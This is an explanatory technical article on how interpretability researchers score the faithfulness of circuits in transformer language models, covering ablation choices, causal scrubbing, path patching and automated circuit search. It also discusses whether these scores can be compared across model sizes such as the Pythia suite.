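# Circuit faithfulness scores and model size: causal scrubbing, path patching and distributed alignment search

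## Circuits, ablation and the question of model size

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a neural network's internal parts to work out which computations it performs. One of the main things they study is the circuit, a small part of a network hypothesised to produce one particular behaviour. To test the hypothesis, they overwrite everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives, which gives a faithfulness score. Most of this work concerns language models that are small by present standards, and it is not obvious how the scores should change as models grow. Lower scores in a larger model could mean that it no longer uses the small model's mechanism, or that the test no longer works.

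### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token that might come next, with higher logits for more probable tokens. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector for each token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At the start, this vector holds only an encoding of the token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each head and MLP reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original encoding and all earlier outputs.

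That sum lets researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from A to B if B reads from the stream after A has written to it. Because B's input is a sum, an experimenter can replace A's term for B alone and leave it unchanged for every other component that reads the stream. The number of edges grows quickly with model size. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 156 components and about eleven thousand edges, counting one per pair. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has more than half a million edges.

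### The running example

The most closely studied circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). A model doing this task should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads of seven types.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads supply much the same signal by attending to "and", the token after the first "John". They can do this because previous-token heads have marked "and" as coming after "John". At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to make later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name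 to the output.

Wang and colleagues found two heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name and called them negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later explained that when earlier components already predict a token that appears in the text, these heads attend back to that token and lower its logit. Such heads are now called copy-suppression heads. On ordinary text, this mechanism curbs naive copying and accounts for 76.9% of the effect of the head that the team studied most closely. On IOI, it works against the right answer.

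Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the model's preference for "Mary" dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally copy the name to the output, had started doing so. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it is a problem for almost every score that depends on removing parts of the model.

### Ablation and counterfactual inputs

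Ablating a component means overwriting its activation, the vector it outputs on a given input. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its value on a different prompt, called the counterfactual input. The prompt on which the experimenter is testing the model is called the clean input. For the sentence above, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the counterfactual "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer.

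These choices can affect the results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used means instead. But a mean preserves whatever is constant across the prompts being averaged. Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

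Resampling has a similar problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that swapping activations between two prompts reveals only the components that handle the difference between them. The counterfactual that Tigges and colleagues use also contains a repeated name, so a component that detects only that some name is repeated, but not which name or where, would have the same value in both runs. Ablating it this way would change nothing, however much the model needs it. To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to track.

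Published work has no common standard for ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks an ablation method down into six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate nodes or edges. It finds that no two of the earlier studies it compares match on all six.

### Putting a number on what survives

The usual measure of behaviour on IOI is the logit difference:

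LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit difference between the right and wrong names, averaged over many such sentences, is 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The measure ignores any component that raises or lowers both names equally, such as one that only predicts that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust it most where metrics disagree. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer.

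The main alternative is the KL divergence, which compares the full model's whole output distribution P with the circuit's distribution Q, summing over every token t in the vocabulary:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

KL divergence equals zero only when the circuit and the full model have identical output distributions. It can give a very different result from logit difference. For example, the full model might give "Mary" a probability of 49%, while a circuit gives "Mary" 5% and "John" 0.14% and spreads the rest over other words. The circuit's logit difference is about 3.6, as good as the full model's, but its KL divergence is large because it has mostly stopped predicting names. A drawback of KL divergence is that it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

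A faithfulness score then compares circuit with model. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26 heads and found that the mean logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use a version that also subtracts a baseline:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. The baseline m(∅) can change the score substantially. If all activations come from the counterfactual with the roles swapped, the model in effect processes the swapped sentence, and m(∅) is about −3.56. A circuit that leaves the two names tied then scores 0.5, although it would score 0 on a plain ratio.

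The test so far is one of sufficiency, which checks whether the circuit alone still produces "Mary". A test of necessity ablates the circuit and checks whether the behaviour collapses. Passing one test does not imply passing the other. The name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, but they fail a naive necessity test because the backup heads take over the copying when the name movers are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough, so removing one does not change the output.

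A high sufficiency score also does not guarantee a good explanation. Wang and colleagues scored a smaller circuit that left out the backup and copy-suppression heads. Its logit difference was 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit. But the smaller circuit did worse on their completeness test, which removes the same subset of heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still agree. The fuller circuit also failed the hardest version of this test, in which a greedy search found subsets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

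### A ladder of model sizes

When a score differs between two models, something other than size may be the cause. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the suite described in *Pythia* largely to control for this. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens each, and released 154 checkpoints of each model. A difference in score between two of these models therefore cannot come from training on different text.

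| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

The control is good but not perfect, because the learning rate and the shape of the network also change between sizes. The 1B model, for example, has a third as many heads as the 410M model. For a test that counts heads or edges, the number of components may well matter more than the number of parameters.

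The effect of size is much harder to isolate without a series of models from the same family. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, a single-author preprint, Venkatesh (2026) counts how many heads must be ablated, in order of importance, to destroy 80% of a behaviour. For copying from repeated random tokens, the count is 22 in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but between 2 and 6 in three Qwen2.5 models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's grouped query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The counts may also not be comparable, because ablating one shared part disrupts every head that uses it. Comparing only Pythia-1.4B with Qwen2.5-7B would suggest that circuits get more compact with size, which is the opposite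 of what the two Pythia models show.

Researchers have studied circuits across only a limited range of model sizes. Tigges and colleagues stopped looking for circuits at 2.8 billion parameters because of the compute required. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how consistent circuits are across examples, covers models up to 4 billion parameters and leaves open whether its pattern holds in larger ones. There seems to be no published study across model sizes of causal scrubbing, a test that resamples every activation in all the ways that should not matter if a hypothesis is correct.

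### What a falling score could mean

Shao and colleagues note that most direct circuit discovery has used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The models in wide use are often far larger. If circuits found in small models carry over to larger ones, researchers can learn about large models from small ones, which take less compute to study. Otherwise, much of what the field knows may apply only to the models in which it was found.

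If an IOI circuit scores 0.9 in a small model and 0.6 in a large one, the large model may perform the task differently. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names. The final step may therefore be different in GPT-2 medium, though this evidence does not establish that it is.

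Alternatively, the algorithm may be the same but spread across more heads. If thirty heads move names instead of three, a circuit with a fixed edge budget (the number or share of connections it may keep) will capture less of the behaviour. Stronger self-repair would also distort ablation results, especially in necessity tests.

Alternatively, the mechanism and its spread may be much the same as before, and the score may fall because of how it is measured. For example, copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues found that they raise it in Pythia, because both names are already strongly predicted when these heads act and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often, "John". Leaving them out of a circuit therefore inflates the score in GPT-2 small and lowers it in Pythia. The replacement activations can also distort the score if they put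 the larger model into internal states that no ordinary text produces, because the ablation then disrupts the model beyond removing the ablated components' contribution.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a list of which edges changed cannot tell us which apply. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and in every model above 70M, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The study varied the inputs within each model and did not test size as a cause, but if a search returns different edges for the same computation in one model, we can hardly expect it to return matching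 edges in two.

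## Causal scrubbing and the share of loss recovered

A list of edges does not specify what information travels along them, so two researchers could agree on a circuit and still disagree about how it works. Causal scrubbing tests the explanation as well as the list. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher first states which feature of the input each part of the model represents. The algorithm then swaps each activation for one from a different input that shares the feature. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before. The published version, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, adds that researchers can rerun the test each time they revise the hypothesis, because the experiments follow mechanically from it.

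### From an explanation to an experiment

A formal hypothesis consists of two graphs and a map between them. The graph G is the model's own computation, including the calculation of the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions). The interpretation graph I is usually much smaller, and each of its nodes computes something a person can understand, such as whether a number exceeds 3. The map c pairs each node of I with a different node of G, so that every edge of I has a matching edge in G. Any part of G with no match in I is unimportant under the hypothesis.

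The map shows where a feature is but not how the activation there encodes it. Chan and colleagues therefore test the weaker claim that two inputs with the same value of the feature have interchangeable activations at that node. Interchange interventions, from the related theory of causal abstraction, also swap activations between inputs that differ in the feature and check whether the output changes as predicted.

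In an ordinary network, one activation feeds many later components. Causal scrubbing treats each of those uses separately by rewriting the model as a tree. Wherever two components read from the same node, each gets its own copy of that node and of everything upstream, back to the input. The tree gives exactly the model's output if every copy of the input is the same, but the experimenter can also give different copies different inputs.

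The algorithm draws a random reference input, whose label it will use to score the result, and works backwards from the output. For each important node that feeds the current one, it draws a new input at random from those that match the current input on that node's feature, then repeats the step from that node with the new input as the one to match. For all the unimportant nodes that feed the current one, it draws a single random input unconditionally. Once every branch has an input, the algorithm runs the tree forward and computes the loss. The scrubbed loss is the average over many such runs.

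Chan and colleagues prove that this procedure makes the inputs as random as the hypothesis allows. It gives the maximum-entropy distribution over the tree's inputs, subject to the constraint that each node of I still receives the combinations of values it would receive on ordinary data. This guarantee covers the features in I but not the model's activations, which can reach later layers in combinations that no single text produces.

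The team chose resampling over zero and mean ablation because a fixed value can itself change what the model does. They imagine a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off components during training. The model normally relies on a module M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation would make M2 look useless because M3 would take over. Replacing M2's output with its value from another input would not trigger this switch, so the model's performance would fall, revealing M2's contribution.

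### Three nodes by hand

A small version of an example from Chan and colleagues shows the procedure. Suppose a model receives three numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and should answer "yes" if the first or second exceeds 3. Nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, and node D reads A, B and C and gives the answer. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, B represents whether the second does, and D represents whether at least one does. C is unimportant. One run goes as follows:

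1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 2, 6). Its label is "yes".
2. For D, draw another input whose answer is "yes", say (1, 4, 3).
3. The first number in (1, 4, 3) is not above 3, so for A draw any input whose first number is 3 or less, say (2, 6, 5). The second number is above 3, so for B draw any input whose second number is above 3, say (3, 5, 1).
4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 2 and take A's other two numbers from a further random input. Do the same for B, keeping the 5.
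5. For C, draw any input at all, say (6, 1, 2).
6. Run the nodes forward and compare D's answer with the reference label.

If the hypothesis is right, A outputs "no" for the 2, B outputs "yes" for the 5, and D outputs "yes". This last output matches the label even though no node has processed the reference input. The same holds for every other draw, so the scrubbed model makes no errors.

Under a false hypothesis in which D depends on A alone, B may receive any input. If the first number in the reference exceeds 3, the answer is "yes" whatever B receives. Otherwise the answer depends on B, and a random second number falls on the wrong side of 3 half the time. The scrubbed model is therefore wrong in a quarter of runs.

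### The score and its baseline

Loss recovered puts the scrubbed loss on a scale between two reference points:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

For the baseline, the team shuffles the labels so they no longer correspond to the model's outputs. In the three-number example, three quarters of the answers are "yes", so an output and a shuffled label disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. If the loss is the error rate, the correct hypothesis scores 100%, and the hypothesis that leaves out B scores (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.375, or 33%.

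*Causal scrubbing* sets 0% at the model's loss on shuffled labels, which represents the hypothesis that inputs and outputs are unrelated. This loss is higher than that of a sensible guess made without looking at the input, but the paper uses it because the goal is to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. The appendix describes the percentage as an arithmetic aid and cautions that it means little as a fraction. It can be negative, and it can exceed 100% if scrubbing happens to improve the model.

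The score compares average losses, so it does not measure whether the scrubbed model gives the same output as the original on each input. Chan and colleagues defend this by arguing that an explanation should not have to explain noise. A randomly initialised network does nothing interesting, but an explanation that had to reproduce its outputs would need to account for all their random variation. If the aim is to explain why a model does well on a dataset, variation that does not affect the average loss seems irrelevant.

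The argument is weaker if researchers want to know how the model will behave on other data. A component whose effects average out on one dataset may matter a great deal on another, and comparing outputs, for example by KL divergence, would at least detect those effects. Chan and colleagues rightly reply that even a perfect match of outputs would not show that the claims about the internals are correct, but this does not make the average loss any more informative.

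### Balanced parentheses

The team first applied the method to a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. A balanced string passes two tests. In the count test, it has as many opening as closing parentheses. In the horizon test, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from right to left.

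Based on earlier work on this model, Chan and colleagues believed that a first-layer head computes the proportion of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the string. In their account, MLPs use these proportions to compute the results of the count and horizon tests. Two later heads then carry the count result to the position where the model gives its answer, and a third carries the horizon result there. They tested this account in stages, using 2,000 scrubbed inputs for each stage.

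| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrubbed model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads carry the count result, one the horizon result | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the string opens with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the count result traced to the first-layer head | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Opening check included, with the horizon result split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
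| As above, with a corrected proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Count and horizon accounts combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The broad claims scored well, but the 88% in the second row did not show that the count heads also check the opening parenthesis. The two features usually agree, and causal scrubbing lowers the score only slightly when a hypothesis names a feature that is strongly correlated with the true one. When the team traced the count result to the first-layer head, the score was again 88%. But it was still 84% when that head received a random input, so the evidence for that step is a difference of four percentage points.

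Splitting the horizon test by position reduced the share of loss recovered much more. The third head responds to a failure anywhere in the string, and the algorithm now draws up to 40 separate inputs for it. If even one of them contains a sign of imbalance that the hypothesis does not cover, the head can give the wrong answer. Correcting the proportion for the small amount of attention that the first-layer head gives to earlier positions raised the share of loss recovered by seven points.

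A score of 72% or even 87% does not mean that the hypothesis explains nearly all of what the model does. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a classifier that ignored its input and gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57. It would score 87% on this scale, well above the 72% for the full account. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because scrubbing only rearranges activations from a very confident model, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The scrubbed model is also right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for a classifier that always answers "unbalanced".

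### Induction heads

The second application used a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The model has two induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match best. In the standard account of induction, the query and value come directly from the token embeddings (the initial encodings of the tokens), and the key comes from a previous-token head in the first layer.

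*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on web text, keeping only predictions that follow tokens for which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The paper used 0.213 as its baseline instead of one from shuffled labels, so the scores below are shares of the 0.053 difference between the two losses. The first three columns of numbers show the results of scrubbing the queries, keys or values alone.

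| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Previous-token head and three self-attending heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Self-attending heads treated as if they attend to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
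| As above, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovered only 35% of the loss. Most of what it missed was in the queries, which depend on more than the current token's embedding. For example, three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention patterns vary from text to text, but their outputs hardly change, because every copy has the same embedding. Swapping in a pattern from another text destroys this consistency, even though the heads are doing something simple.

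The hypothesis that scored 91% left four heads unexplained and allowed them to run as normal. Replacing three of them with an explicit approximation lowered the score to 86%, but the team counted this as progress because the new hypothesis permitted more swaps. The last row, which appears in the 2022 draft by Chan and colleagues, adds a crude rule for when the previous-token head attends to a token other than the previous one, such as after certain quotation marks or the word "a".

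In every row, the last column is close to the product of the other three, so the errors compound, at least in this model. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 36%, and the measured value is 35%. For the last row, the product is 88% and the measured value is 89%.

These percentages are not comparable with those for the parentheses because the baselines differ. If the baseline here had been the loss with shuffled labels, and that loss had been 2 (an invented but plausible figure), the standard account would have scored 98% instead of 35% with the same model, hypothesis and scrubbed loss.

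### False hypotheses with good scores

A hypothesis can score perfectly while explaining almost nothing. Suppose the interpretation graph I has a single node, "the string is balanced", paired with the parenthesis model's final output. The algorithm can then only swap outputs between strings with the same label, so the loss does not change and the score is 100%, but the hypothesis doesn't explain the model's internals.

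The same problem arises within larger hypotheses. Causal scrubbing treats two functions as equal if they give the same outputs on every input in the dataset (extensional equivalence). A node labelled "sorts the list" passes whether the model uses quicksort or merge sort. A researcher can distinguish the two only by breaking the node into the steps of one algorithm and pairing each step with its own part of the model. The result also holds only for the dataset, since functions that agree on it may differ on other inputs. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that a researcher may even rewrite part of a model as a lookup table, so an interpretation can pass the test without being mechanistic.

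Errors that cancel are a more serious problem, because they allow a hypothesis with the wrong outputs to pass. Suppose a model should add several digits and a final number that is either +1 or −1, but its answer is always 3 too high, so its average error is 3. Under the false hypothesis that the final number does not matter, causal scrubbing can swap that number at random. The swap leaves the error at 3 half the time, lowers it to 1 a quarter of the time, and raises it to 5 a quarter of the time. The average is still 3, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the errors one input at a time would expose the false hypothesis.

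This can happen with language models because they always have some loss on ordinary text. It cannot happen if the model makes no errors, because scrubbing then has nothing to improve. Chan and colleagues describe a case that resembles the copy-suppression heads in the IOI circuit. An induction head adds 10 to the right token's logit, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis with only the induction head predicts the correct total but misses two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues think such exact cancellation will be rare, but note that it becomes more likely if researchers keep adding helpful components until the score looks right.

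They also show that a hypothesis can add information that the model lacks. In their example, a model must guess one bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. On easy questions, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" earns nothing. The best policy is to guess on easy questions and decline hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model guesses on easy questions but answers hard ones correctly. For each hard question, the algorithm chooses from inputs with the same hypothesised output, and half of these are easy questions on which the model guesses the bit that is correct for the hard question. The scrubbed model therefore answers half the hard questions correctly and none incorrectly. Its average rises to about 2.6 points because the algorithm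 used the right answers to choose the inputs.

Because of such cases, one of the method's developers later suggested describing causal scrubbing as a way to compute a strong prediction from a hypothesis. If performance drops, the prediction and some part of the hypothesis were wrong. If performance does not drop, the hypothesis has passed one of the many experiments it permits, and a critic can look for the permitted swaps that lower performance the most.

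Chan and colleagues propose a formal version of this. An adversary adds a second hypothesis, and the algorithm makes only swaps that both hypotheses allow. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something relevant. In the parenthesis model, for example, splitting the horizon head's input at each position into four separately sampled terms raised the score from 77% to 84%, although the hypothesis had become more specific. The extra sampling had weakened misleading signals that the hypothesis did not explain. An adversary could insist on sampling the four terms together, which the hypothesis also permits, and the score would return to 77%. The scheme is incomplete because the team does not know how to combine two hypotheses that rewrite the model in incompatible ways.

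### Depth, detail and the number of inputs

The tree has one copy of the input for every path through the model, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each layer, a path can go through one of the heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. The two-layer induction model has no MLPs, so it has 9 × 9 = 81 paths. The parenthesis model has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, and GPT-2 small has 26¹², or about 10¹⁷. These figures are too low because they ignore token positions and the separate inputs to queries, keys and values.

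No experiment draws that many inputs, because all the unimportant nodes that feed a given node share one input. The number drawn depends on how far back the hypothesis goes and how finely it divides the model. For the parenthesis model, the simplest hypothesis needs four inputs besides the reference. Tracing the count result back one step raises this to ten, and splitting the horizon test by position requires up to 40 for a single head. If every important node has three important parents, a hypothesis that goes back two steps has 9 branches at its far end, and one that goes back six has 729.

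This could lower the scores of larger models even if researchers understood each part equally well. In the induction model, the score for the whole was close to the product of the scores for its three parts. If that held generally, an explanation with ten parts that each recovered 97% would recover 74% in total, and one with thirty parts would recover 40%. A deep model that took thirty parts to describe would then score much lower than a shallow one that took three, even if every part recovered the same share.

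But the pattern comes from one small model, and the four-term split in the parenthesis model shows that more sampling can also raise a score. A larger model also doesn't need a more detailed hypothesis. A researcher could use the same five-node interpretation at every size, with each node covering a larger part of the model, which would keep the number of draws constant. The experimenter can also limit the draws directly. In the induction experiments, the team used only one replacement text per example, whatever the hypothesis, to make comparisons less noisy.

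### GPT-2 small and the missing size ladder

The largest model with a known causal scrubbing score is GPT-2 small. Variengien, who helped find the model's IOI circuit, applied causal scrubbing to that circuit using 100 sentences. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same template but different names. In one experiment, only the attention heads had to follow the circuit, while all MLPs could pass information along any path. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference. A stricter version that also restricted the paths through the MLPs kept 22%.

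The same circuit had scored 87% in Wang and colleagues' test with mean ablation. Variengien attributes the gap to resampled activations doing more damage here than means, and to causal scrubbing testing paths, whereas the earlier test kept or removed whole heads. In the earlier test, a name-mover head could still receive correct information from an induction head through a path outside the explanation. Noise is unlikely to have caused the gap. The standard deviation across sentences was 57 percentage points in the first experiment, but for 100 independent sentences that implies a standard error of about 6 points.

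Variengien took the results to mean that the circuit is probably one of the best short descriptions of how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths matter too. For comparisons between models, it may matter more that one circuit in one model can score 87%, 50% or 22% depending on the test. A difference of that size between a small model and a large one could not be attributed to scale unless the tests were identical.

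Without a study across model sizes, it is unclear whether loss recovered falls as language models grow. Existing scores run from 72% to 93% for the parenthesis classifier, from 35% to 91% for the two-layer language model, and from 22% to 50% for GPT-2 small. This apparent decline cannot be attributed to model size because the three cases also differ in task, baseline, level of detail and number of resampled inputs, and the GPT-2 figures are for logit difference instead of loss.

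The Pythia models would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers would need to use the same interpretation graph, dataset and sampling rules at every size, and find the matching components in each model separately. They would also need to report the raw losses, because larger models usually have lower loss, which changes the score's denominator even if the hypothesis is equally good at every size.

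## Path patching and what is held fixed between two model sizes

A path patching hypothesis only has to list the connections that matter, not what information they carry. Software can search for such a list, so researchers have compared circuits in many more models than anyone has studied with causal scrubbing. Matching a list in a small model to one in a large model is harder, and the choice of match can determine whether the score falls.

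### Changing what one component sends to another

To patch the edge from one component, A, to a later one, B, the experimenter replaces A's contribution to B's input and to nothing else. If that input is x on the clean prompt, it becomes

x − A(clean) + A(counterfactual)

In the IOI circuit, A might be an induction head and B an S-inhibition head. If the counterfactual sentence has three unrelated names, the signal from A to B no longer carries the information that a name has occurred twice. The drop in the logit difference measures how much the model depends on that connection.

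Wang and colleagues used a version of this to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the output. For one sender and a chosen set of receivers, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the counterfactual, and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's counterfactual output. Hold every other attention head at its clean value, let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute, and record what the receivers would now output.
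3. Run the clean prompt once more with the receivers set to those recorded values, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so the measured effect includes what passes through them. Later studies usually treat MLPs as separate nodes and would count those routes as separate edges. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a general formalism for claims about where in a model a behaviour is located, and as efficient enough to run on real models.

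### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a circuit C, the experimenter patches every edge outside it in the same run. Each component B then receives

Σ A(current) over the edges in C + Σ A(counterfactual) over the edges outside C

where A(current) is what A computes in this run from its own partly replaced inputs. The normalised faithfulness score f then places the circuit on a scale from 0, for the model with every edge patched (∅), to 1, for the intact model (M). It can be negative, and it exceeds 1 if the circuit omits components that work against the right answer.

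Studies also differ in when they take the average. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the score for each pair of prompts and then averages the scores. Others average m first and then compute one score. Suppose that m(M) − m(∅) is 4.0 for one pair and 0.2 for another, and that the circuit recovers 3.6 of the first and −0.2 of the second. The two scores are 0.9 and −1.0, which average to −0.05, but the score computed from the averages is 0.81. If a larger model has more prompts on which the two answers are nearly tied, the first method could give it a lower score for that reason alone.

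Another choice is whether to keep only the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which does this, from source-level evaluation, which also keeps every other outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Source-level evaluation is more lenient, and probably more so in larger models, because selecting one edge keeps all of a component's outgoing edges. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has about 145 of these, counting one per receiving component, while one in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1,025. For the edges shared by their copying circuits, the team found that accuracy was higher under source-level than edge-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B.

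### How a search chooses the edges

Researchers now rarely assemble circuits by hand. ACDC, one of the main automated methods, starts with the whole graph and patches the edges one at a time. It permanently removes an edge if patching it changes the model's output by less than a threshold τ. The change is usually measured by KL divergence. The small changes from the removed edges add up. When Bayat Makou and colleagues set τ to about 0.0006 in Pythia-1.4B, the finished circuit had a KL divergence of 0.50 from the full model.

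ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from a few runs, however many edges there are. Patching an edge changes B's input by A(counterfactual) − A(clean), so a linear approximation to its effect is

effect of A→B ≈ (A(counterfactual) − A(clean)) · ∂m/∂x

where ∂m/∂x is the gradient of the measure with respect to B's input. The estimate can be poor if m has levelled off at the clean input, because the gradient there is close to zero even if the full replacement would matter. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages gradients from several points between the clean and counterfactual inputs. A search then typically keeps the edges with the highest scores.

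Mask training instead gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fully the experimenter patches it. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers together to preserve the model's output while keeping as few edges as possible.

Model size limits the choice of method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It used exact patching of every edge and mask training only on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, because on larger models the first takes too long and the second needs too much memory. For the larger models, it relied mostly on gradient estimates.

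Two search methods can return very different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues' ACDC circuits completed 88% of the copying prompts correctly. EAP-IG circuits completed 2% with the same number of edges and 60% with five times as many. The team attributes this to EAP-IG ranking edges independently, which means the top-ranked edges may not form connected paths.

### The faithfulness curve and its summaries

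A search that ranks edges gives a circuit of any size, so a researcher can plot f against the share of edges kept, k. Mueller and colleagues summarise this curve with two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. A circuit without copy-suppression heads may favour the right name more strongly than the full GPT-2 small model does, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help with a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on it.

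In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten values of k between 0.1% and 100% and joins the points with straight lines. The last two points, 50% and 100%, span half of the range. Since f is 1 by definition when the circuit is the whole model, a ranking that recovers nothing until half the edges are present still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings in the benchmark have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75, so a CPR of about 0.25 is in effect the lowest score.

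Small circuits have little influence on either number, because all circuits with up to 5% of the edges together account for one twentieth of the area. This may partly explain why EAP-IG is the best method on average in the benchmark but did so badly in Pythia-1.4B, where the ACDC circuits kept only 2.8% of the edges. The tasks and measures also differed.

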